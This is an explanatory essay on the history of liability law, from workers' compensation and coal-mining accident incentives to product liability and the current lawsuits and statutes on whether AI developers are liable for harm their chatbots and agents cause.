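Suppose a machine in New Jersey has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing its operator. Before the 1911 law, the employer could expect to pay about half a year's income, or $370, for such a death, which averages $3.70 a year. Under the law, the payment is worth $1,840, or $18.40 a year. A guard that removes the danger for $10 a year would therefore save the employer money only under the law.

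The law still gave employers too little reason to buy some guards that were worth their cost. If the death costs the family ten years' income, or about $7,400, the average loss is $74 a year. An employer who pays only $18.40 of that has no financial reason to buy a $40 guard. The cap on benefits therefore reduced employers' incentive to prevent accidents as well as families' compensation.

Most employers met their new obligations by buying insurance, which could weaken the incentive further. If every factory in an industry pays the same rate, a factory that fits guards saves nothing on premiums. Experience rating addresses this by basing a firm's premium on its own accident record. But if the insurer bases half of the premium on the firm's own expected claims and half on the industry's, a guard that prevents $18.40 in claims saves the firm only $9.20, which no longer covers the guard's $10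 cost.

Early experience rating was more accurate for industries than for individual firms. Insurers started with each industry's national accident record and adjusted it for the generosity of each state's benefits. They then raised or lowered a firm's premium based on an inspection or its past claims. Mine inspectors, for example, compared each mine with an ideal one, and safer mines paid lower premiums. Today the smallest American firms usually pay a standard rate for their industry, while the premiums of very large firms depend almost entirely on their own claims. Large firms can also insure themselves.

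Employers who passed the cost of compensation on through lower wages still had an incentive to prevent accidents. Preventing an accident would save them on premiums or claims, and they would not have to reverse the wage cut. If anything, workers might accept lower pay to work in a safer factory.

Higher payments could also make workers less careful, since an injury would cost them less. Employers cited this form of moral hazard to argue for keeping benefits at or below two-thirds of wages. Economic theory alone cannot predict whether accidents will rise or fall when employers have more reason to prevent them and workers have less.

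### What happened to accident rates?

The main historical evidence comes from studies by James Chelius, David Buffum and Price Fishback, which Fishback and Kantor summarize. Most of the studies relied on states having changed their laws in different years. If deaths fell more in a state that had just changed its law than in states that had not, the law is a more likely cause than some national trend. All the studies focused on deaths or serious accidents because employers began reporting many more minor injuries once the laws took effect.

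| Accidents studied | Evidence | Change after the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from machinery other than motor vehicles (Chelius) | 26 states, 1900–1940 | Lower under both liability acts and workers' compensation |
| The same deaths (Buffum) | The same data, with more adjustments for differences between states | Lower, but in some versions the change was small enough to be chance |
| Railroad accidents (Buffum) | Effect of the federal liability law | Lower |
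| Coal-mining deaths (Fishback) | 23 states, 1903–1930 | 20% higher under liability acts, 28% higher under workers' compensation |
| Coal-mining deaths (Buffum) | A similar sample that he assembled himself | 25% higher under liability acts, 19% higher under workers' compensation |

Chelius's result for machinery is encouraging but fragile. He used death certificates, which defined causes of death consistently across states, and 87 percent of the deaths in the machinery category happened at work. He also accounted for each state's safety regulations. However, he divided deaths by the whole labor force because he did not know how many hours people spent near machines. If a state's factories mechanized faster or slower than the national average, the state's death rate in his data would change for reasons unrelated to the law.

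Buffum reproduced Chelius's result when he used the same method. He then tried other methods, adjusting for factors such as the share of workers in mining, in unions and in large firms. The estimated effect remained negative but shrank, and he could not rule out that the laws had no effect. When he used work deaths reported by the states, he found an increase. Fishback and Kantor attributed much of that increase to better reporting, since the states' reporting rules varied and may have changed over time.

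Buffum's finding on railroads fits the view that employers respond to liability, but it is hard to attribute to one law. Fishback and Kantor describe it as an effect of the 1906 act, which the Supreme Court struck down after about a year and a half. Any lasting improvement must have come mostly from the 1908 act or from something else. The federal law also covered all interstate railroads at once, so its effect is harder to separate from other changes in the industry.

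### Why did more miners die?

Fishback found that the death rate in coal mining was 20 percent higher under liability acts, after taking account of coal prices, strikes, mining regulations, the use of cutting machines and the number of days the mines were open. This was a large increase, amounting to one more death a year for every 965 men working full time. It implies a rise from about 5.2 deaths per 1,000 men to 6.2.

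Fishback and Kantor attribute the rise in coal mining accidents under workers' compensation to the way miners worked and were paid. Men who dug or loaded coal were paid by the ton, so a miner could earn more by filling his car before he set new props under the roof. If the roof fell and injured him under the old law, his employer could plead contributory negligence, and he would probably get little or nothing. Under workers' compensation he would be paid, so he stood to lose less money by taking the risk.

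The company could not easily stop him. Miners worked in separate rooms, often in remote parts of the mine, and roof conditions kept changing. A mine foreman might need a whole day to visit 60 men, while a factory foreman could see as many in about two hours or watch them from a catwalk. Preventing roof falls would have required many more supervisors, and paying compensation was apparently cheaper. Managers at Stonega put more emphasis on safety after Virginia's law took effect, and mines elsewhere introduced first-aid teams and safety training, but these measures did not provide anyone to check the props in each miner's room.

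In a factory, by contrast, an employer could put a guard over a blade once and protect everyone who used the machine. Employers were also taking more control over how people worked. Witt argues in *The Transformation of Work and the Law of Workplace Accidents, 1842-1910* that the old law was based on the assumption that skilled workers ran much of their own work, and that workers' compensation both reflected and sped up the shift of control to managers. A factory manager who could redesign a job could also make it safer, but in the mines, miners still controlled much of the work.

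Compensation could increase mining deaths without making miners more willing to die. Only one mining accident in 50 to 100 was fatal, and a miner who skipped a roof prop was more likely to expect a bruise or a broken leg. If compensation led him to take more chances with roof falls, some of the extra falls would kill him or his workmates.

The explanation fits workers' compensation better than the liability acts. As Ranney notes, courts held that those acts left contributory negligence in place, so a miner who failed to set his props would usually still have lost his case. Yet deaths rose by 20 or 25 percent under the acts too. Miners may have expected better settlements anyway, or something else may have raised deaths in the states that passed the acts.

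Better reporting could explain part of the increase, since reports of fatal accidents also rose somewhat when workers' compensation began. But federal agencies collected data on coal-mining deaths separately and in more detail than on most industrial accidents, so changes in state reporting rules should have mattered less. Fishback and Kantor do not completely dismiss better reporting as an explanation.

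Who sold the insurance may also have mattered. In an earlier version of his study, Fishback found that deaths rose by 23 percent where employers had to buy compensation insurance from the state and by 20 percent where the state competed with private insurers. Where only private companies sold it, the increase was smaller and could have been due to chance. One possible reason is that private insurers did more to reward safe mines, but Fishback did not test this.

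Fishback and Kantor are too generous to the mine owners when they conclude that the change did not harm miners, who had chosen to give up some safety for higher earnings. Companies often paid little or nothing for the time a man spent setting props, so they could have encouraged safer work by changing how they paid, without sending a foreman to every room. A miner who hurried could also endanger people who had not chosen the risk.

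Safety regulation did not make up for the lack of accident prevention. In *The Irony of Reform*, Fishback (2006) found that large coal companies limited the scope of mine safety laws and weakened their enforcement. They also pressed for rules that inspectors enforced more against miners than against managers. States with larger factories adopted factory safety laws earlier, but officials often enforced those laws poorly too.

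### Modern evidence

Later research suggests that workers' compensation prevents deaths but has a less certain effect on less serious injuries. *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1989) combined a 1982 survey of American workers with new federal data on work deaths, and estimated that death rates would be more than 20 percent higher without workers' compensation. Every state had such a law by then, so the estimate had to be inferred from differences in benefits. It supports the view that higher benefits save lives, but it is a less direct test than a study of the original laws' adoption would be.

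Most modern studies find that nonfatal injury rates rise when benefits do. Some workers may take less care, and a few may pretend to be hurt, which is easier with back pain than with an amputation. Others may report injuries they would previously have kept to themselves. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations but cannot be sure they have succeeded.

In *Asymmetric Effects on Fatality Rates of Changes in Workers' Compensation Laws*, Gentry and Viscusi (2019) used confidential federal records of work deaths to examine changes in state rules other than the weekly cap on benefits, such as those on medical care and how long payments last. Death rates fell significantly when states made their laws more generous, but did not rise significantly when states cut back. This may be because employers who have bought safer equipment have little reason to remove it when benefits fall. If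 so, a temporary increase in liability could have a lasting effect on safety, mainly where the precaution is a machine or a building rather than a supervisor's time.

Raising benefits does less to encourage employers to prevent injuries if workers are afraid to claim them. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, cite estimates that American workers do not file claims for up to half of the injuries that qualify. In one survey, 20 percent of workers feared losing their jobs if they filed. Experience rating can make this worse, because an employer can keep its premium down by discouraging claims as well as by preventing injuries.

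American employers can generally dismiss workers for any reason, but from the 1970s courts in many states began to let workers sue employers who fired them for claiming compensation or reporting illegal conduct. Johnson and colleagues compared changes in injury rates between states that had adopted this rule and states that had not. Injuries and illnesses fell by 11 to 13 percent, starting the year after adoption, although the rule did not raise benefits. Employers also complied better with safety regulations. The effect was larger in unionized workplaces, where workers had more help making claims.

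Many legislatures passed their own bans on such firings, but these had less effect on average. Those protecting workers' compensation claims made no measurable difference overall, possibly because many carried weak penalties. Injuries fell more in states where employers faced stiffer penalties for breaking the law.

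## How did manufacturers become liable, and does AI count as a product?

Workers' compensation stopped most injured workers from suing their employers but left them free to sue the company that had made the machine. That right had been worth little in the nineteenth century, because a manufacturer usually wasn't liable to people it had no contract with. Courts began removing this protection in earnest in 1916, and from 1963 they held manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even without proof of carelessness. Whether this stricter rule covers AI is unsettled.

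### The end of privity

In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), the Court of Exchequer ruled that an injured mail coach driver could not sue Wright, the contractor who provided the coach, because Wright's promise to keep it in repair was to the Postmaster General. The driver, Winterbottom, worked for another contractor, who supplied the Post Office with horses and drivers. The coach broke down, threw him from his seat and lamed him for life. One judge warned that if the court went one step beyond the contract, "there is no reason why we should not go fifty." Lord Abinger, who had also decided *Priestley*, feared that if Winterbottom could sue, so could every passenger, and even a passer-by, when a coach overturned.

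Courts soon made exceptions to this contract requirement, called privity. In *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852), New York's highest court let a woman sue a firm that had labeled a jar of poisonous belladonna as dandelion extract, although her husband had bought it from a druggist. The court reasoned that such a mistake put life in immediate danger, whoever the buyer was. In *Devlin v. Smith* (1882), a scaffold collapsed and killed a painter. The court cleared his employer, who had hired an experienced scaffold builder, but let the claim against the builder go ahead.

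*MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916) made the exception the general rule in New York. Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer. When the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled, the car collapsed and threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, but there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect. Buick argued that it owed a duty only to the dealer. Judge Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that the dealer was the one person almost certain not to use the car. He held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care when carelessness would foreseeably endanger life and people other than the buyer will use the product without testing it. He wrote that this duty came from the law and did not depend on a contract.

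Other states followed over the next few decades, but victims still had to prove negligence. Gladys Escola, a waitress, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when one exploded and cut her hand deeply. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), the California Supreme Court upheld her award because a jury could infer negligence from the explosion itself. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but thought the court should stop treating negligence as the basis for liability. He argued that a manufacturer can anticipate and guard against some hazards that the public cannot. He also argued that an injury can overwhelm one person, while the manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost among its customers. He added that a victim can seldom challenge a company's evidence about its own factory.

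Shaw had also wanted to place the risk on whoever could best guard against it, but he thought that was the workers. By Traynor's time, few people could inspect what they used.

Traynor's view became law in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). William Greenman's wife had given him a combined saw, drill and lathe. A piece of wood he was shaping flew out of the machine and hit him on the forehead. His experts testified that the screws holding parts of the machine together were inadequate. The manufacturer argued that he had not reported a breach of its warranty as promptly as contract law required. Traynor, now writing for the whole court, replied that the claim did not depend on a warranty. A manufacturer was strictly liable if it sold a product knowing that people would use it without inspecting it, and a defect injured someone. The purpose was to make manufacturers bear the cost instead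 of victims who were "powerless to protect themselves." Most states adopted some version of this rule.

### What makes a product defective?

Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for an injury its product causes only if the victim shows that the product was defective. American courts recognize three kinds of defect.

| Defect | Meaning | Factory machine | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The item departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was | A gear has a crack | An installation error leaves one hospital's copy without its safety filter |
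| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk | The gears have no guard | An agent can restart a conveyor without checking whether anyone is near it |
| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk | No label says that the blade keeps turning after shutoff | The developer does not tell hospitals that its system often misses one type of tumor |

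Manufacturing defects are the easiest to prove but will probably be uncommon in AI, because copies of a model are normally identical. A victim could argue that every false answer departs from what the developer intended. The developer can reply that it never specified the answer to each question and knew that some answers would be wrong. A court would then have to ask whether a better design would have produced fewer wrong answers.

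To decide whether a design is defective, many courts compare its risk with the cost of avoiding it. Suppose an AI agent running a warehouse has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of restarting a conveyor while someone's arm is inside, causing a $300,000 injury. The expected loss is $300 a year. If a sensor that blocks the restart costs $60 a year and has no other drawbacks, the design without it is probably defective. A negligence suit would involve nearly the same comparison, so strict liability for design defects is often close to negligence in practice.

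California is more favorable to victims. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a victim can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or the victim can show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Putting that burden on the company could matter a great deal in AI cases, because the developer holds the training records and test results.

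A victim may struggle to challenge the model itself, because retraining it to handle one topic more safely might make it worse at another, and only an expensive expert could tell. It is easier to argue that the system needed age checks, spending limits or confirmation steps, because a judge can understand them and other companies may already use them.

Product liability also rarely covers purely financial losses. In *Seely v. White Motor* (1965), Traynor himself declined to extend strict liability to a trucker's lost profits. So the man whose agent agreed to a 24,000-franc sponsorship would gain little from a ruling that the agent was a product.

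### Why injured workers sued the machine's maker

After *Greenman*, a worker who lost a hand in a press could collect compensation from the employer and then sue the press's manufacturer for full damages, including pain and suffering, as the young worker in *Bexiga* did. In an insurance-industry survey from the 1970s, workplace accidents accounted for about a tenth of product liability claims but more than 40 percent of payments for bodily injuries.

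Suppose a worker suffers $500,000 in damages, receives $120,000 of it in workers' compensation, and wins the full $500,000 from the manufacturer. In most states, the employer or its insurer can take back its $120,000 from the award. Leaving aside legal fees, the worker ends up with $500,000 and the employer pays nothing on net, even if poor training contributed to the accident. Some states limit this result. Illinois and Minnesota let the manufacturer recover part of the damages from a careless employer, generally up to the amount of the workers' compensation. Others let the jury assign a share of fault to the employer, which reduces what the manufacturer owes and may leave the worker with less than the full $500,000.

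A manufacturer can also avoid liability if the employer made the machine dangerous. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a plastics company had cut a hole in the safety gate of a molding machine to speed up production, and the machine injured a teenage employee's hand. New York's highest court cleared the manufacturer because the machine had been safe when it left the factory.

The same questions would arise if the warehouse agent restarted a conveyor and injured an employee. The employee could claim compensation from the warehouse and sue the agent's developer. That suit could rely on a defect if the agent is a product, but would require proof of negligence if it is a service. The developer might answer that the warehouse had switched off a confirmation step, but this defense is weaker when the developer runs the system on its own servers and could have seen or prevented the change.

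A contract could then shift the cost back to the warehouse. Courts in most states enforce an employer's clear written promise to indemnify a supplier, even though the employee cannot sue the employer. OpenAI and Google require some indemnities from business customers, so the wording of those clauses could determine whether the developer or the deployer ultimately pays for an employee's injury.

### Is a chatbot a product, a service or speech?

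Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had become deeply attached to Character.AI chatbots imitating characters from *Game of Thrones*. In its motion, excerpted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company compared the case to earlier failed suits over music, films and video games. It argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred her claims, and that product liability law did not apply to a service or to intangible ideas.

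*Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, let most of the claims proceed. Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, much as a beer seller had asserted its customers' rights in an earlier case. But she found that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She distinguished an algorithm that carries out a person's choice of message from an AI system that makes the choice itself. She was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage, so the defendants could raise the argument again with more evidence.

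Free-speech advocates objected to the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's analysis "cursory," and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling was wrong. Their objection has merit, because people read a chatbot's answers for their meaning and the First Amendment protects readers as well as speakers. But speech can still lead to liability. Claims Journal (2026) reported that in July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue a defamation claim over false accusations that he says Google's Bard chatbot made. A developer that calls its chatbot's output speech may find it harder to argue that it should not be liable for false statements.

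Conway separated the app's design from the ideas it conveyed when deciding whether it was a product. Courts have long refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia by two readers who needed liver transplants after relying on it. But the court suggested that software might be a product if it failed to do what its makers designed it to do.

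Garcia complained about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and also about the lack of age checks, the chatbots' humanlike mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that her claims arose from defects in the app rather than from its ideas or expressions. The court drew on a Florida case that treated Lyft's app as a product, in which the app had allegedly distracted a driver.

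This distinction works well for a missing age check but less well for a chatbot's personality. A developer who trains a model to sound affectionate has made a design choice, but users experience that choice only through the words the chatbot writes. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Lawyers could make the same argument about almost anything a chatbot writes, so appeals courts may want a narrower test.

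Conway's ruling on Google could matter more to the rest of the industry. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the underlying model and supplied the specialized computing power that Character.AI needed. Conway held that, if this was true, Google could be liable as the maker of a defective component. Merely publishing similar technology would not have been enough. By the same reasoning, a hospital patient could have a claim against the developer of a foundation model that another company had turned into a diagnostic tool, provided that the model itself was defective or its developer had substantially helped to integrate it into the tool.

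The order assumed that Garcia's allegations were true and did not find anyone liable. *The Warning Label*, by the newsletter writer scenarica, reports that the parties then settled, along with families in other states, before an appeals court could review the ruling. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that early victories like this might give plaintiffs false hope.

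OpenAI has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable for criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A victim's widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. In the coordinated San Francisco cases, which include *Raine* and numbered 33 by December 1, 2026, OpenAI says that ChatGPT is a service. The families say its design was defective because it put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

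Older cases favor OpenAI. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, observes that courts have typically viewed software as a service. A service provider tailors its work to each customer, and courts ask only whether it took reasonable care. ChatGPT tailors its answers, but OpenAI also distributes one system to millions of people who cannot inspect it, which is the situation Traynor had in mind. His reasons seem to apply to a chatbot at least as well as to a bottle of Coca-Cola. The EU has avoided this argument by including software in its new product liability rules.

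Whether software counts as a product matters less when it is part of a physical machine. In *Benavides*, nobody doubted that a Tesla was a product, and the jury found that the car was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn adequately.

### Does Section 230 protect AI companies?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a Facebook user posts a lie about a neighbor, the neighbor can usually sue the user but not Facebook. The statute does not protect a company from liability for content it helped to create.

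An AI company could seek protection under Section 230 by arguing that its model only rearranges what other people wrote, in its training data and in the user's prompt. That argument is weaker when the chatbot composed the harmful sentence itself than when an AI search tool quotes a web page word for word. The defendants in *Garcia* relied mainly on free speech and the claim that their app was not a product. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defenses for chatbots.

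Social media cases show that plaintiffs can avoid Section 230 by suing over a company's own design, though judges disagree about how far this works. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court let some claims proceed over an algorithm that had recommended harmful videos to a child, while a New York appeals court held in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025) that Section 230 still protected recommendations, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. A chatbot company has a weaker claim to protection than either platform, because users made the videos and posts in those cases.

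A California case also shows that plaintiffs can win without proving that software is a product. In 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that social media platforms were not products, but she let negligence claims against them proceed and held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred those claims. When Meta raised Section 230 again before the trial of a plaintiff known as K.G.M., Kuhl (2026) pointed the company to her earlier ruling. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features. A federal judge in California had disagreed with Kuhl on the product question in 2023 and allowed product claims over particular features of the same kind of platform.

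| Case | Decision | Did it establish liability? |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* (May 2025) | The app's design could support product claims | No, the parties settled |
| *Benavides* (August 2025) | A car with driver-assistance software was defective | Yes, a jury verdict |
| *K.G.M.* (March 2026) | Social media companies designed features negligently | Yes, a jury verdict, but for negligence and not over a chatbot |
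| *Starbuck* (July 2026) | A defamation claim over a chatbot's statements could proceed | No |
| San Francisco ChatGPT cases | Product status still in dispute on December 1, 2026 | No |

States can also sue a company for deceiving consumers, whether it sells products or services. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, mainly alleging that it had made unfounded claims about the safety of its products. These allegations are still unproven, and a penalty paid to a state does not necessarily compensate an injured person.

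### Did product liability make products safer?

The evidence that product liability improved safety is weaker than supporters of liability usually assume. In a 1988 study, the legal scholar George Priest compared accident rates with the growth of liability and found no clear sign that one had affected the other. Accident rates had already been falling for decades, though, so national figures could easily hide a modest benefit.

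In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that liability is probably not worth its legal costs for many widely sold products. A company that sells millions of cars already has reasons to make them safe, because accidents damage its reputation and regulators can punish it. Polinsky and Shavell reviewed studies of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine and found no good evidence that lawsuits had made these products safer. Vaccine lawsuits had raised prices and driven manufacturers out of the market. Polinsky and Shavell thought the case for liability was stronger where customers and regulators put less pressure on a company.

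John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that studies of a few products could not support such a broad conclusion. They thought Polinsky and Shavell expected too much of markets and regulators and too readily dismissed the value of letting injured people hold a wrongdoer to account. Lawsuits can also supply the information that markets and regulators need, since a company may have to hand over internal documents.

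Some lawsuits have clearly changed products. After a Kansas woman died of toxic shock syndrome, a jury in 1985 ordered the tampon maker Playtex to pay $10 million in punitive damages. The judge offered to reduce the award if the company stopped selling its most absorbent tampons, and it did. But one case cannot show how often this happens, or how many useful products companies abandon because they fear being sued. A 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore found that companies generally spent more on product research as their liability costs rose, but less when those costs became very high.

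The best-designed skeptical study concerns small aircraft. In 1994 Congress largely barred lawsuits against manufacturers over aircraft more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) found that a plane became less likely to crash once it passed that age. They concluded that pilots and owners took more care when they could no longer expect to collect from the manufacturer. This resembles the explanation for the rise in coal-mining deaths under workers' compensation. However, the study provides little evidence about how liability affects design, because a manufacturer cannot redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago.

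An AI developer can often redesign a system after releasing it, sometimes within days, so liability could prompt it to improve systems already in use. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November, while it was still fighting Garcia's suit. Both companies were also under pressure from regulators, legislators and the press, so the lawsuits may not have been the only reason for these changes.

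## Which current laws and bills put AI harm on producers, and which protect them?

American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product. The European Union has settled the question by statute, and from December 9, 2026, its rules will make producers pay for injuries that defective software causes. California and Colorado have each blocked one way of shifting blame. Britain has protected people in the driver's seat of self-driving cars. Congress has not passed a general law on who pays for AI harm. One pending bill would let victims sue developers under federal law, and another would protect developers whose tools professionals use.

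### Europe's new product rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the European Union's 1985 product liability rules and covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. It defines software as a product, and its preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance (2024) notes. In effect, it makes software subject to the strict liability rule that Traynor announced in *Greenman*. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

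The directive clarifies whom the patient with the missed tumor could sue. The contractor that built the diagnostic system would be its manufacturer. If a defect in the underlying foundation model made the system defective, the model's developer could be liable too, and the patient could collect the whole loss from either company. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as most of the largest AI companies are, the patient could also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU. The hospital would be liable under the directive only if it had substantially modified the system without the manufacturer's involvement, though the patient could still sue it for negligence under national law.

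The patient must prove that the system was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but the directive makes both easier to show. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant records, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the developer refuses, if the system obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if the system violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. The AI Act's design requirements for human oversight could count as such rules once they take effect.

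If the system was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury. If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The developer can rebut all these presumptions, which resemble the inference of negligence that helped Gladys Escola.

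Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. A developer that still controls its system cannot use this defense if the defect came from its software, an update, or its failure to provide an update needed for safety.

A producer also cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, so the $100 caps in AI companies' terms of service would not apply to these claims. In 1948, Britain similarly voided any employment term that would restore the fellow-servant rule.

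The directive also prevents the result in *Benavides*, where Tesla's share of the compensatory damages fell because the driver was mostly to blame. Under the directive, a producer's liability to the victim stays the same even if someone else's conduct contributed to the injury. A bystander could collect her full loss from the developer, which might then recover part of it from the careless user.

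A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was at fault, and the directive sets no formula for deciding which. The preamble gives the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the harm. In most cases the rule will probably work like comparative fault, but it allows a result as harsh as contributory negligence.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the victim used the property only for work, and loss of data, unless the victim used the data for work at all. It does not cover purely financial losses, so the man whose agent agreed to a 24,000-franc sponsorship could not claim under it. Nor could the volunteer whose reputation an agent attacked, or a job applicant whom a hiring tool unfairly rejected.

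Claims over a chatbot's advice may also be harder to win because the preamble excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, from the definition of a product. A developer could argue that a wrong answer is only information, as the publisher of the mushroom encyclopedia did in *Winter*. The argument would be weaker for a diagnostic system, whose function is to read scans correctly.

An injury also does not prove that a product was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Suppose a developer tells hospitals that its system misses 2 percent of tumors, and testing confirms this. A court might find no defect, in which case the patients whose tumors the system missed would recover nothing from the developer. Courts consider how a company presents its product, so an honest warning about errors may help a developer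 even though a waiver would not.

Producers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. AI developers may rely heavily on this defense, because they often cannot predict what a model will do. But it would not excuse a developer that skipped a known method of testing. Finland and Luxembourg rejected this defense under the old rules, and the directive lets countries keep such laws.

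### When national law is late

Each member state must write the directive into its own law by December 9, 2026. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. But national courts must interpret existing law to match the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the government for the delay.

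The 1985 rules will still apply to products already on the market. Courts may therefore have to decide whether a chatbot released in November 2026 becomes a new product when its developer substantially changes it in 2027. The answer could matter for years because many people will keep using systems released before the deadline.

### Why the EU withdrew its AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people suing for negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused the AI's harmful output. The rules would have covered deployers as well as developers, and harms that the product rules leave out, such as discrimination.

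The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew it that October. Industry groups had argued that the proposal was unnecessary alongside the AI Act and the new product rules. The Commission was also trying to reduce regulation that it thought made European companies less competitive. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, objected that withdrawing it would leave victims and businesses with legal uncertainty.

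The critics' point about overlap is reasonable for physical injuries, where a patient can use the product rules against the developer. The overlap is much smaller for a job applicant, who must rely on national discrimination and negligence law. A patient suing the hospital must also prove that it was careless, without the presumptions that would help against a manufacturer.

### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

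Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to assess their systems' effects and manage the risks. Weeks before the act was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, the state replaced it with a narrower law. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) calls the new law a lighter framework focused on disclosure.

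From January 1, 2027, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers important decisions about people, including those on jobs, housing, loans and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, according to Ogletree Deakins (2026). If an AI system contributes to a decision that breaks the state's discrimination laws, section 6-1-1707 requires courts to divide the fault between the developer and the deployer.

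Suppose an employer uses a hiring tool that unlawfully screens out older applicants, and a rejected applicant wins $100,000. If the court finds the developer 40 percent at fault, the developer owes $40,000 and the employer owes $60,000. Neither can enforce a contract that shifts its share to the other. The indemnity clauses in many AI contracts would therefore be void, just as agreements to give up injury claims were void in most American states in the nineteenth century. Both companies can still buy insurance.

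Colorado's old AI law imposed joint and several liability, according to a comparison in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The new law does not create this liability but preserves it where existing law allows it. Where it does not apply, the applicant loses $60,000 if the employer goes bankrupt.

Developers also keep a strong version of the misuse defense. A developer is not liable under section 6-1-1707 if the deployer used its system in a way the developer had not intended, marketed or agreed to. The developer can then also enforce an indemnity, provided it gave the deployer the required information about the system's uses and limits. This is more favorable to developers than the rule in *Moran*, where the cologne maker had to pay for a use it had not intended but could have foreseen.

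Usage policies also matter more under the Colorado law. The law doesn't cover a general chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for important decisions and its usage policy forbids that use. An employer that secretly used the chatbot to rank applicants could still face a discrimination claim, but the developer would have a good argument that the new law did not apply to the developer, even if many employers were ignoring the policy.

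The law creates no new right to sue, so an applicant must use existing discrimination law. The attorney general enforces the rules on notice, correction of data and human review. Companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general acts.

Businesses had complained that the 2024 act was expensive and unclear, and Polis had signed it with reservations about its effect on the technology industry. A duty to take reasonable care can be hard to follow when nobody knows which tests would satisfy it. But that duty applied before anyone was hurt, and Krieg DeVault notes that the new law omits it. The incentive to test for discrimination now comes mainly from lawsuits that applicants may not know they can bring.

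### California's ban on blaming the software

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to every kind of harm but makes only a limited change to the law. It added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code, which bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

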